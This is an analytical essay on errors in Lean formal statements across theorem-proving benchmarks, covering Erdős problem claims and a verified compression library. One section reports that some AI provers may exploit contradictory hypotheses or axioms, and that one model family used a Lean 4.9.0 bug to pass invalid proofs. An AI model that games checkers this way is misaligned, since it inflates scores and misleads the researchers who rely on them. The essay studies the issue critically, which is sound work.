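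The search produced 4,833 findings, including 398 that Ammanamanchi and colleagues count as mechanically certified defects. Dividing either number by 10,318 would not give an error rate, because the 13 versions contain only 6,844 different problems and a single statement can trigger several warnings. Seven of the versions are of miniF2F, so one faulty statement can count seven times.

Many of the warnings are false alarms. The team examined 55 warnings from ProverBench and found that 13 concerned statements that did contain the necessary condition, but in a form the checker did not detect. Even when the condition is missing, the statement may still be correct, because the unusual case may not affect the conclusion.

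The certified defects also need careful interpretation. Half of them, 199, are axioms in ProverBench. Rute (2025) had started a thread about that benchmark, *ProverBench*, on the Lean community's forum the day it was released, and Alex Meiburg soon noticed axioms in roughly a third of the problems. If that estimate is right, many of those problems have more than one axiom.

Some of these axioms introduce a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. One problem concerns a linear function T with T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5. These two facts should be hypotheses about a particular T. As axioms, they apply to every linear function of the same type, including the one that is always 0, so 0 = 3. Other axioms are less harmful. Thomas Zhu pointed out that in some two-part problems, the result of part (a) had become an axiom for part (b). Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example of a flagged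 axiom that is true: −1 < −a/(1 + a) whenever a > −1. It doesn't introduce a contradiction, but it lets the prover use the fact without proving it.

The 79 counterexamples, 55 of them in the full FormalMATH collection, are more decisive because each one shows that a formal statement is false. But these checks don't compare the formal statement with the natural-language problem, so a statement that is true but expresses the wrong theorem can pass all of them.

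### Reading every problem

For *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared all 488 miniF2F problems with their formal statements by hand and corrected more than 300 of the Lean statements. They classed 88 problems as simplified and another 81 as excessively simplified, meaning that the goal had changed significantly. They found 16 problems that could not be proved as written, 13 of them in the test half.

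The auditors of miniF2F found errors in about 40% of its formal statements. They made more corrections than that, presumably because they also rewrote statements whose only fault was giving away an answer that contestants had to find. They published two corrected versions. For miniF2F-v2s, they edited the English or the Lean until the two matched. For miniF2F-v2c, they restored the original competition questions, leaving out the answers and including the multiple-choice options.

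The corrected editions also have problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues certified eight defects in each, including three counterexamples, whereas Ospanov and colleagues report that every statement has a proof that compiles. A statement with a counterexample cannot be proved, so either the files changed between the two audits or one team made a mistake. One of the printed examples, a multiple-choice question whose answer is 2, also lists the wrong options. The competition's options included 0, 1 and log₂ 5, but the corrected Lean statement offers 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32. The statement is still provable because 2 is on both lists.

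The automatic checks appear to miss many defects in ProofNet. They certified five in a Lean 4 port of the benchmark. *Ground False* (2026), an audit that combined Lean checks, a language model's judgment and human review, found 104 false statements among 367 and another 100 that were unfaithful but not false, together 56% of the collection. The two audits may have used different ports, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. In six other benchmarks, the same method found that between 4.8% and 60.0% of statements were unfaithful, depending on the benchmark, so the error rate for one benchmark is a poor guide to another.

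*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, 2026) is a smaller audit that covers released proofs as well as statements. It examined 635 miniF2F proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. None contained `sorry`, and the only extra axioms came from eleven Kimina proofs that used `native_decide`. The files released as Goedel-Prover-V2's proofs were the benchmark's statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs.

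Yang and colleagues also report that 15.2% of the statements in DeepSeek's miniF2F test set do not match their problems. That figure comes from software that scores how similar two texts are, not from reviewers. It is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate that experts found in another project, but two methods can produce similar rates while flagging different problems.

### Easier statements

A misformalization can make a theorem easier or harder to prove, depending partly on whether the mistake is in the hypotheses or the conclusion. Leaving out part of the conclusion weakens the theorem because there is less to prove. Adding a hypothesis also weakens it because the prover has more to work with.

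Problem 6 of the 1983 Olympiad takes the side lengths a, b and c of a triangle and asks for a proof that

a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0

The problem asks for a proof of an inequality about the side lengths of a triangle, and then asks when equality holds. In several versions of miniF2F, the formal statement assumes that a, b and c are positive real numbers and that each is less than the sum of the other two. These hypotheses are correct, since they hold exactly when the three numbers are the side lengths of a triangle. The conclusion correctly states the inequality but omits the equality case, so a proof that Lean accepts would be an incomplete answer at the Olympiad. Harmonic, the company behind the prover Aristotle, has a version that adds that equality holds if and only if a = b = c.

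Ospanov and colleagues instead leave a blank in miniF2F-v2c, where the prover has to write the condition for equality and then prove it correct. This is closer to what contestants faced, but a prover could fill the blank with the equation itself, which would turn the claim into "the expression is 0 if and only if the expression is 0". So someone still has to judge whether the answer is a real one.

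Formal statements of maximum problems often leave out part of what was asked. A question from the 2000 AMC 12, an American competition, asks for the largest value of an expression, which is 112. The MiniF2F version requires only a proof that the value never exceeds 112. A complete answer would also show that some choice of numbers reaches 112.

A formal statement can also omit a condition from its conclusion. One ProofNet exercise is to find a prime p dividing 312 for which a group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup (a subgroup of a particular size that fits symmetrically into the group). The formal statement does not require p to be prime, so the prover can choose p = 1 and use the subgroup with one element.

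A weaker statement can be harder to prove. "X is 2, 4, 6, 30 or 32" is weaker than "X is 2", but a prover given the weaker statement also has to work out the answer.

### Harder and false statements

Leaving out a hypothesis makes a theorem stronger, because the conclusion then has to hold in more cases. The stronger theorem may well be harder to prove, and it may be false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that missing hypotheses and missing conclusions both usually make a problem easier. They are right about missing conclusions but have the effect of missing hypotheses backwards.

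A formal statement that omits a hypothesis can still be true, as an example from Ammanamanchi and colleagues shows. An exercise in Axler's linear algebra textbook takes a linear map T from a finite-dimensional space V and asks for a subspace U of V that shares only 0 with the null space of T (the vectors T sends to 0) and that T maps onto its whole range. ProofNet's formal statement omits "finite-dimensional", which makes it more general than the exercise, but it is still true. Lean's standard axioms include the axiom of choice, which implies that every subspace of a vector space has a complement, and a complement of the null space is a suitable U. Ammanamanchi and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that the theorem fails without the omitted hypothesis.

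An early CombiBench statement was false. The problem, from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad, takes 997 points in the plane, marks the midpoint of every pair in red, and asks for a proof that there are at least 1,991 red points. The Lean version didn't require the points to be different, and if all 997 coincide, there is only one red point. It also counted each point as the midpoint between itself and itself, which would have made a proof easier. CombiBench's later version fixes both errors.

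In other cases every hypothesis is present, but the arithmetic means something else. Problem 5164 in FormalMATH compares two sets of numbers. M contains every number of the form a² + 1, and N every number of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N contains everything in M, and it also contains 1, which M does not. So M is a proper subset of N, and the formal statement is meant to express this:

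```
{x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1} ⊂
  {x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5}
```

In Lean, `ℕ` denotes the natural numbers, which have no negatives, so subtraction stops at 0. For b = 1, Lean computes 1 − 4 as 0 and then adds 5.

| b | b² − 4b + 5 on paper | The same expression in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 17 | 17 |

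In Lean, N is {5, 10, 17, ...} and M is {2, 5, 10, 17, ...}. The claimed inclusion is false because 2 is in M but not in N, though the reverse inclusion holds. Doing the arithmetic in the integers would fix the statement.

Lean's arithmetic can also make a true problem harder without making it false. Deming Xu, a participant in Rute's discussion, struggled to get DeepSeek's model to prove that x = 3/4 if

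2 + 1/(1 + 1/(2 + 2/(3 + x))) = 144/53

On paper, the equation implies that no denominator is 0. In Lean, 1/0 is 0, so the left-hand side also has a value at x = −3, x = −4 and x = −11/3. The values there are 8/3, 3 and 2. None equals 144/53, so the theorem is still true, but the prover has to deal with three cases that a contestant can ignore.

### Vacuous statements

FormalMATH's `algebra_56552` is about a sequence of whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. For every positive n, the terms whose positions divide n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n always divides aₙ. The sequence begins 2, 2, 6, 12, and for n = 4 the condition says that a₁ + a₂ + a₄ = 2 + 2 + 12 = 16. This is a genuine theorem and takes some thought, but the formal version has a two-line proof:

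```
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n := by
  have h := ha 0
  simp at h
```

The hypothesis `ha` covers every natural number, including 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so for n = 0 the sum on the left is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore implies that 0 = 1, and any conclusion follows from it. The same proof would work if the conclusion were that n divides aₙ + 1.

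The hypothesis here omits "for positive n", which makes it more demanding and the theorem weaker. A repair has to restore those words and also exclude 0 from the conclusion. If the conclusion still covered 0, the theorem would change from vacuous to false, because it would require 0 to divide a₀. That happens only if a₀ is 0, and nothing in the problem determines a₀.

An early CombiBench statement failed for a similar reason. It was meant to make N the shortest period of an infinite repeating word, so it required that no smaller number be a period. But shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period and no word meets the requirement.

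### Answers to a different question

Some formal statements pose a different problem from the original, not a stronger or weaker version of it. Problem 6 of the 1981 Olympiad defines a function f recursively, and the task is to find f(4, 1981). In the MiniF2F version, the task is to prove a formula for f(4, y + 1) in terms of f(4, y). A contestant could use that formula to find f(4, 1981), but would still have to work out the value.

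One calculus problem in ProverBench is to find an indefinite integral, with the usual "+ C" for an arbitrary constant. Lean's integral sign means the definite integral over the whole real line, which is a single number. The formal statement therefore sets a fixed number equal to a function plus C, for every value of C.

Several ProverBench errors come from Lean's auto-implicit feature. If a statement uses an undeclared name, Lean may treat it as a new variable that can take any value. One problem is to find the derivative of eˣ at x = e, where e is about 2.718. The formal statement never defines e, so it covers every real number, and Meiburg called it correct by accident. Another problem is to prove that 4kxy − 1 never divides xᵐ + yⁿ. The Lean version has an undeclared z in place of xᵐ + yⁿ, so it means that 4kxy − 1 never divides any number, which is false when k = x = y = 1 and z = 3.

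Niels Voss, who found the second error, looked at three ProverBench problems and could refute all of them. One was already false in English. The problem was to prove that for any real number α, there are infinitely many pairs of positive integers p and q for which p/q is within 1/q² of α, but no such pair exists if α is −2.

The third statement has another mistake, which the forum discussion doesn't mention. The problem is about the remainder when the product of k² + 1, for k from 1 to p − 1, is divided by a prime p, but Lean's `range (p - 1)` runs from 0 to p − 2. For p = 7, the intended product leaves remainder 4, as the problem claims, but the Lean product leaves remainder 2.

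A faithful translation of a false problem is also false. Another ProverBench item gives the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u stands for y − 2x. For n = 0, this gives x = 1 and u = 0, so y = 2, which makes the left side of the equation 4 and the right side 8. The source swapped x and u. The Lean version repeats this mistake and also omits the definition of u.

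### Why Lean divides by zero

Many of these errors arise because Lean computes a value for 1/0, and for 2 − 3 in the natural numbers, instead of rejecting them. Lean's functions must return a value for every input, so Mathlib defines x/0 as 0 and gives default values to other undefined expressions, such as 0 for the square root of a negative number.

These choices do not create contradictions. Mathlib's division agrees with ordinary division whenever the divisor isn't 0, and theorems that need this condition include it as a hypothesis, so one must prove that b is not 0 to conclude, for example, that (a/b) · b = a. *Some Junk Theorems in Lean* collects the stranger consequences of the library's conventions, including a value for the zeta function at 1.

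The benefit is that many other theorems need no such condition. The rule (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c holds for every c, since both sides are 0 when c is 0, so users don't have to prove that c is nonzero. Similarly, the formula for changing variables in an integral doesn't require the function to have an integral, because Mathlib sets both sides to 0 when it has none.

One alternative is to require a proof that the divisor is nonzero for every division. *Adventures in Formalization 4* (Mario, 2015) quotes Dominic Mulligan as saying that the proof assistant Agda does this, although it tries to find the proof itself. Under this rule, writing 1/(2/3 + 4/5) requires proofs that 3, 5 and the sum are nonzero. Mario also describes a set-theoretic design in which 1/0 lies outside the domain of division and evaluates to the empty set.

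Others have proposed a logic with a third truth value for statements about undefined things. In *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, Paulson (2021) objects that this confuses mathematics with computation. A computer's test of x = x can reasonably give no result if calculating x never finishes, but in mathematics, giving up the rule that every statement is true or false would be a drastic way to avoid 1/0.

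The default values save work in proofs but make statements riskier to write. Some of the conventions are hard to guess. In one miniF2F problem, r is a real number with r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3, and the task is to prove that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. Mathlib defines real powers by way of complex numbers, so (−8)^(1/3) is 1, not −2. Some negative values of r therefore satisfy the hypothesis but not the conclusion, and Ospanov and colleagues proved in Lean that the statement was false.

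Even auditors can get Mathlib's default values wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the logarithm of every negative number as 0, but in Mathlib the logarithm of −2 equals the logarithm of 2.

Joseph Myers, who maintains a collection of Olympiad problems in Lean, described his rule for division in Rute's discussion. If a hypothesis contains a division, he adds the hypothesis that the divisor is not 0. If the conclusion contains one, he requires the prover to show that the divisor is not 0. He leaves the condition out only when it is obvious. The rule makes explicit what a reader of the original problem would take for granted.

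Not everyone follows Myers's rule. A 1990 AIME problem has an equation with three fractions, and miniF2F's formal statement assumed that each denominator was nonzero. Under the rule, those assumptions belong in the statement. Ospanov and colleagues removed them as unwarranted help because the contest paper does not mention them. The theorem is true either way, so the disagreement is about what the problem's wording implies. *Ground False* describes judgments of faithfulness as subjective and lacking consensus, and cases like this one limit how precise any error rate can be.

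### Rival versions of one benchmark

Corrections have not reached everyone who uses miniF2F. Zheng and colleagues wrote the original for an older version of Lean, and other teams have since translated and repaired it separately. Google DeepMind keeps its own version for testing AlphaProof, with the known false statements removed and many others strengthened to match the English. The audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues shows how much the choice of version matters:

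| Version of miniF2F | Statements | Certified defects |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiyu Yang's Lean 4 port, November 2023 | 488 | 13 |
| The same port, later | 488 | 6 |
| miniF2F-v2, each edition | 488 | 8 |
| Kimina team's test set | 244 | 1 |
| Harmonic | 485 | 0 |

Unfaithful statements can remain even when the score is 0. One problem is to find 2∗6, given the definition a∗b = aᵇ + bᵃ. Harmonic's version requires only a proof that 2⁶ + 6² = 100, so the prover doesn't have to apply the definition.

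Harmonic's corrections were available by the spring of 2025, but Rute said that few people used them because the company had also changed which problems were for testing and which for training. Someone later republished the corrected statements with the original split. An error that Harmonic had fixed remained in the Kimina team's version, where the fourth root of 11 was written as 11 to the power 1/4. Lean treated 1/4 as a division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0. This turned the fourth root into 1 and the hypothesis into the claim that a power of 1 equals 1/5. Zhu sent the team a correction in May 2025, and they adopted it the same day.

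ProofNet also has several versions, including Lean 4 ports by DeepSeek and by rahul3613 (*ProofNet-lean4*), and ProofNet#, which Auguste Poiroux maintains. The automatic checks found one certified defect in ProofNet# and five in DeepSeek's port. Papers often don't specify the benchmark version, so two scores under the same name may come from different sets of problems.

A benchmark can also change because the library changes. ProofNet includes an exercise from Rudin's analysis textbook about perfect sets, which are closed sets without isolated points. Mathlib had no such concept when the benchmark came out, so ProofNet spelled out the definition. ProofNet# uses `Perfect`, which Mathlib's contributors added later. A mathematician would treat the two statements as the same, but in Lean, a prover that starts from the old one must prove that its definition agrees with `Perfect` before it can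 use the library's theorems about perfect sets.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise anyone who publishes a benchmark to name the versions of Lean and Mathlib it was written for. That makes old scores easier to interpret, but the statements may still stop compiling when Mathlib changes. Someone then has to update them, and the updated version also has to be checked.

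## What misstated problems do to scores, training and claims

In the miniF2F problem `mathd_algebra_275`, (⁴√11)^(3x − 3) = 1/5 and the task is to find (⁴√11)^(6x + 2), which is 121/25. In the faulty version mentioned above, the fourth root of 11 becomes 1, so the hypothesis is 1 = 1/5. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved this version. The proof is misleading as a test result, because the prover gets a point without doing the algebra in the original problem. It would still be accurate as a training example, since the reward records only that the formal theorem has a proof, which is true. But it would be wrong to claim that the prover had derived the value 121/25, even though Lean checked the proof correctly.

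A problem's formal statement limits what a score measures, what a prover learns and what people can justifiably claim. An error in the statement can be serious for one of these and harmless for another.

### Scores on corrected problems

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested how defects affect scores. They took 20 problems with certified defects from four datasets, corrected them by hand, and ran two small provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the original statements. On the corrected ones, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two.

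All 20 original statements were unprovable, so the only possible score was zero and corrections could only raise it. The experiment confirms that impossible problems lower scores, but by less than the number of defects might suggest, since the provers still failed on 17 and 18 of the 20 corrected problems.

Weakened statements raise pass rates. ProofNet# repairs ProofNet statements that were weaker than the textbook exercises, and the provers Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested had lower pass rates on the repaired versions.

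Both effects are visible in the work of Ospanov and colleagues on miniF2F. They gave five provers the original formal statements and then the corrected ones from miniF2F-v2s, with 32 attempts at each problem. These are the results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on the test half, by type of defect in the original:

| Defect in the original statement | Problems | Solved before correction | Solved after correction |
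|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Simplified | 40 | 36 | 29 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 37 | 27 |

On balance, the prover lost 17 problems that it had solved only in an easier form and gained five that had been impossible. Its score on the whole test half fell from 73.4% to 68.1%. If it had gained 17 problems instead of five, its overall score would have stayed the same even though at least 34 results had changed. A stable score after corrections is therefore poor evidence that the original statements were sound.

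Unprovable statements affect scores more as provers improve. With 13 of them among 244 test problems, a perfect prover could score at most 94.7%. A weak prover would have failed most of those problems even if they had been stated correctly, but they may account for most of a strong prover's failures.

### Starting from the problem in English

Benchmarks usually give the prover a formal statement written by someone else. Ospanov and colleagues also tested an AI system that was given only the English problem, as a contestant would be. One model, the autoformalizer, had up to 128 tries at translating each problem into Lean, and a prover then had 32 attempts to prove the translated statement.

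They scored the outcome in two ways. Their "full score" rule gives credit for any proof that Lean accepts, even if the theorem is far easier than the problem. Their "Olympiad setting" gives no credit for excessively simplified theorems but still gives full credit for milder simplifications. The table shows the results on the test half for the best pair of models, Kimina's autoformalizer with Goedel-Prover-V2.

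| Version of miniF2F | Full score | Olympiad setting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% | 49.2% |
| v2s, with corrected statements | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| v2c, with the original competition questions | 65.6% | 61.5% |

On the original benchmark, the choice of rule changes the score by 28.3 percentage points, or 69 problems. Lean had accepted a proof for all 69. On v2s the difference is only 4.5 points.

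The models are the same in every row, so better proving does not explain the rise from 49.2% to 69.7%. Ospanov and colleagues attribute it to the quality of the corrected benchmark, in which the English and the Lean match. Some of the rise may also come from a change in the task. Where the formal statement contained the answer, v2s adds that answer to the English problem, so a theorem that includes it now counts as a correct translation. In v2c the system has to find the answer itself, and the score is 61.5%.

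The paper's abstract summarizes these results differently, giving the best accuracy on the original benchmark as about 36% in one place and 40% in another, and on the corrected benchmark as 70%. The 70% matches Goedel-Prover-V2's score, but the 40% matches that of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which scored 40.2% in the Olympiad setting. When the same prover is used on both benchmarks, the improvement is 20.5 points, not the 30-point difference between 40% and 70%.

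Corrections can also change which prover looks better. With Kimina's autoformalizer and the full-score rule, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B led Kimina's own small prover by 69.7% to 60.2% on the original problems but trailed slightly on v2c, by 55.7% to 56.1%. When both provers received the hand-corrected formal statements from v2c, DeepSeek's led by 64.4% to 57.0%. The translation step must therefore account for some of the change, and bad statements alone don't explain DeepSeek's lead on the original problems.

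### Practising on the wrong problem

Training can tolerate far more unfaithful statements than testing can. Hubert and colleagues argue that each machine-translated statement is useful to AlphaProof "regardless of its fidelity" to the original problem, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove the statement.

If a model trains on arithmetic problems with stored answers and one of those answers is wrong, the model loses reward for answering correctly. When a translation into Lean is wrong, by contrast, the model practises on a different problem from the one intended, but the reward for that problem is still correct. For example, a prover that disproves the faulty FormalMATH statement about the sets M and N learns nothing about the original problem, but it gets correctly rewarded practice with Lean's subtraction, which will come up in other problems.

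AlphaProof's results support a modest version of this argument. Its translator got only 60% of a sample of Olympiad problems right at the first attempt, so many of its 80 million training statements were probably unfaithful. AlphaProof nevertheless proved or disproved a growing share of those statements during the main training loop, until only a fraction remained undecided. Its scores also rose on problems that specialists had formalized by hand, so it evidently still learned things that carried over to faithful statements. The results don't show whether it learned as much as it would have from faithful statements alone. Testing that would require training a second copy on only faithful statements, with the same amount of computation.

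A prover can be rewarded for its work on a false statement only if it has the option to disprove it. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was rewarded only for proving the given statement, so false statements wasted computation, though they taught the model nothing wrong.

Nobody can disprove a vacuous statement. Disproving "if H, then C" requires a case in which H is true and C is false, and no such case exists if H contradicts itself. The statement can only be proved, and the quickest proof is usually to derive the contradiction from H. AlphaProof's random choice between proving and disproving therefore neither removes these statements nor marks them as defective.

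Filtering can even make vacuous statements more common. Suppose that 60 of 100 translated statements are faithful, 30 are false and 10 are vacuous, and the starting model can prove 30 of the faithful ones and nine of the vacuous ones. Keeping only what the model can prove leaves 39 statements and raises the vacuous share from 10% to 23%. These numbers are invented, but the share rises whenever contradictions are easier to find than real proofs. A preference for harder problems counteracts this. AlphaProof's scheduler gives less time to statements that the network always solves, so those with obvious contradictions should soon drop out. The remaining vacuous statements will tend to have contradictions that take some reasoning to find, which may be useful practice.

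### Whether provers learn to look for defects

Thomas Zhu suggested in Rute's forum discussion in May 2025 that DeepSeek's model may have learned during reinforcement learning to recognize and exploit errors in formal statements. He had noticed DeepSeek's proof of `mathd_algebra_275`, a problem that Kimina's prover had not solved. The proof used `exfalso`, a tactic that replaces the current goal with `False`, so that the prover only has to find a contradiction among its assumptions.

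That is plausible, but this proof is weak evidence for it. Once the fourth root of 11 has become 1, the conclusion becomes 1 = 121/25, which is also false, so every valid proof must use the contradiction in the hypothesis, whether or not the prover was searching for one. The contradiction is also easy to find by accident. Zhu gave a one-command proof, `norm_num at h`, which simplifies the hypothesis numerically, an ordinary first step with an equation like this one.

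Deriving a contradiction is also a normal part of sound proofs. If a theorem assumes that n is odd and the proof splits into even and odd cases, the prover must rule out the even case by showing that it contradicts the assumption. A model could learn `exfalso` from thousands of such proofs without ever seeing a defective problem. A better test would give the model pairs of similar statements, one sound and one vacuous, before and after reinforcement learning. If training had taught it to look for defects, it should begin more of its attempts on the sound statements by searching for contradictions than it did before.

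There is stronger evidence that the same family of models exploited a fault in Lean 4.9.0, because the small model kept using one technique where it had no mathematical purpose. Those proofs were invalid, whereas the proof of `mathd_algebra_275` is valid and a stricter checker would accept it too.

In the same discussion, Rute warned that DeepSeek's model might have "solved" some ProverBench problems by using their contradictory axioms, which would have inflated its score. He was surprised that the benchmark contained such errors, because the original DeepSeek-Prover paper had described filtering false and vacuous translations out of the training data.

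Skill at finding defects can be useful if someone looks at the results. AlphaProof's practice at disproving statements helped it quickly eliminate most of the wrong candidate answers at the 2024 Olympiad. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that provers can also detect errors in formal statements, since an unexpectedly easy proof gives people a reason to reread what they wrote. Disproof training helps most with false statements, because a disproof shows that the statement is false. If the statement is weak or vacuous, the prover returns an ordinary proof, and only a suspicious reader will notice the problem.

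### Erdős problem 124

A benchmark can contain some bad statements and still be informative, but a claim to have solved an open problem usually depends on a single statement. Several examples come from the problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom launched a website in 2023 to collect them, and by early 2026 it listed 1,179. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version.

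In November 2025, Harmonic's prover Aristotle found a proof of Erdős problem 124 and wrote it in Lean without human help, but the statement it proved was weaker than the one Erdős probably intended. Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle on the problem, described his work on Erdős problems in a guest post on the Xena blog that December. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, he used ChatGPT to explain known proofs and Aristotle to formalize them, and formalized solutions to about ten problems with little human intervention.

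The problem starts with a set of different whole numbers d₁, d₂, …, dᵣ, all at least 3, for which

1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/(3−1) + 1/(4−1) + 1/(7−1) = 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these numbers, where each power of a given number is used at most once.

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* sets out two versions in Lean. Aristotle proved the version that Erdős published in 1997, in which the powers of each chosen number d start with d⁰, which is 1. In the version from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, the powers start with dᵏ for some k above 0, and the chosen numbers must have no factor shared by all of them. That condition is necessary because if every d were even, every sum would be even too.

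Allowing the 1s makes the problem much easier, as a short argument shows. Put all the powers in order of size and let x be any one of them. By the formula for a geometric series, the powers of d smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these amounts for every d gives at least x − 1, because of the condition on the fractions, so x is at most 1 more than the total of the smaller powers. If sums of the smaller powers already reach every number up to their total T, then adding x to those sums extends the range to T + x without a gap.

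With 3, 4 and 7, the list of powers begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. Sums of the three 1s give every number up to 3, and adding the next five powers in turn extends this to 6, 10, 17, 26 and 42. Without the 1s, the list begins 3, 4, 7, 9, and no sum equals 1, 2, 5 or 6. The argument then fails at the start, and a proof has to show that every large enough number is a sum.

In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked the Lean forum whether the result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm the statement. Bloom then explained that Aristotle had correctly solved the easier of two versions of the problem, which Erdős had asked in at least one source. He thought it was about as hard as a competition problem and doubted that many people had seriously tried it.

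Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the case a misformalization, but according to Bloom the Lean statement matched a question that Erdős had published, so any error was in what Erdős wrote. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have left out a condition by mistake in two obscure collections of problems. As some evidence against this, he noted that the 1996 paper did not mention the easy argument, so its four authors may have overlooked it.

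The proof supports a narrower claim than "AI solved Erdős problem 124". Google DeepMind lists the two versions as separate theorems and credits Alexeev and Aristotle only with the one they proved.

### Other Erdős problems

Some errors did come from the translation into Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention a missing hypothesis in problem 56 and a wrong condition in problem 480. The formal statement of problem 480 required m to be nonzero instead of n, so it did not exclude n = 0. Harmonic announced that Aristotle had solved "multiple open Erdos problems", but the mathematician John Baez noted that its proof for problem 480 was trivial and relied on the error.

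Anyone who compared the Lean version of problem 480 with the English could have found the misplaced condition. For problem 124, they would also have needed to know that an earlier paper contained a harder version.

The largest count of such cases comes from proofs in ordinary language. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a research agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open in December 2025. A model picked out 212 promising answers, and mathematicians could definitely grade 200 of them:

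| Result | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

About four in five of the correct answers addressed the wrong question, often a trivial one. Most of these errors arose because Aletheia lacked the definitions that Bloom's site uses and applied another accepted meaning of a technical term. Other problems were missing a condition, either on the website or in Erdős's own papers. Thirteen answers addressed the intended problems, but eight of those problems already had solutions in the literature.

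Feng and colleagues conclude that formal verification cannot help with misread problems. This is true of checking proofs, but translating a problem into Lean might have helped with some of the ambiguous terms. Lean requires a precise definition of each term, so a reader can see which meaning the translator chose, though the reader still has to know which one Erdős meant.

Sometimes the original paper contains the error. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved the nontrivial question posted on Bloom's site. The site had copied it accurately from a paper Erdős published in 1995, so comparing the two texts would not have revealed the error. Feng and colleagues learned that the paper's formulation was flawed only after consulting outside experts.

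Careful selection makes such surprises less likely. For a newer benchmark from Epoch AI, Bloom chose 68 Erdős problems that seemed especially difficult and interesting and were still open in August 2026. AI systems must write complete Lean proofs or disproofs. Specialists are less likely to have missed a trivial solution to a problem they have tried hard to solve, though its Lean version could still contain a new mistake.

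### A verified program and its specification

Claims about software depend on the specification in the same way. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) describes lean-zip, a compression library that the Lean developer Kim Morrison wrote with Claude between February and April 2026. Its main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a chosen limit, at any compression level, and then decompressing it gives back exactly the same data.

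*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attempt to break the library by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. In 105 million runs, the application's own code had no memory errors, which is impressive for software that handles compressed files. But the test exposed two faults. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need. The other was in the archive-handling code, which no proof covered, and allowed a denial of service, in which certain inputs stop the program from working properly. The report attributes this second fault to "a missing specification".

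The theorem above could not have ruled out the second fault because it covers only files that the library's own compressor produced, and an attacker can send a file that no compressor would produce. To cover such files, the developers would need another theorem about what the program does with arbitrary input, including how much memory it may use.

A reader in bumbledraven's thread *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026) objected to the report's title because neither fault was in code that Lean had proved correct. The objection is fair, since the proof did establish the theorem as stated. The mistake was to call the whole program "correct" when the theorem covered only one property of two functions.

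A specification can be wrong as well as incomplete. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs, nine of them in code without proofs. Cryspen, which makes the libraries, replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software (2026), then reported three, locating two of them in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on encryption keys designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. If the specification departs from the published standard, code can satisfy the specification and still not implement ML-KEM.

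## Trials of ways to check the statement

Almost every formal statement discussed above has a source written in English, such as the published standard for ML-KEM. A kernel takes only formal expressions as input, so it cannot decide whether a statement is faithful to such a source. Lean could compare the statement with a second translation, but someone would still have to check that one against the English. The English can also be unclear about what its author intended, as Erdős problem 124 shows. Researchers have therefore looked for features that bad translations tend to have, or tried to imitate the judgment of a careful reader.

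### What compiling shows

The easiest faults to detect are those that produce an error message. A statement with an undefined term does not compile, so nobody needs to read it further. Translation systems also use these messages to correct their drafts, with mixed results. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, built a translator on GPT-5.2 and tested it on 227 statements from university textbooks, with and without access to Lean's messages. Access raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 percentage points on average, but 22 of those points were translations that failed a check of their meaning. With all its tools, the translator produced 198 translations that compiled, and human reviewers found that at least 54 of them differed in meaning from the textbook statements.

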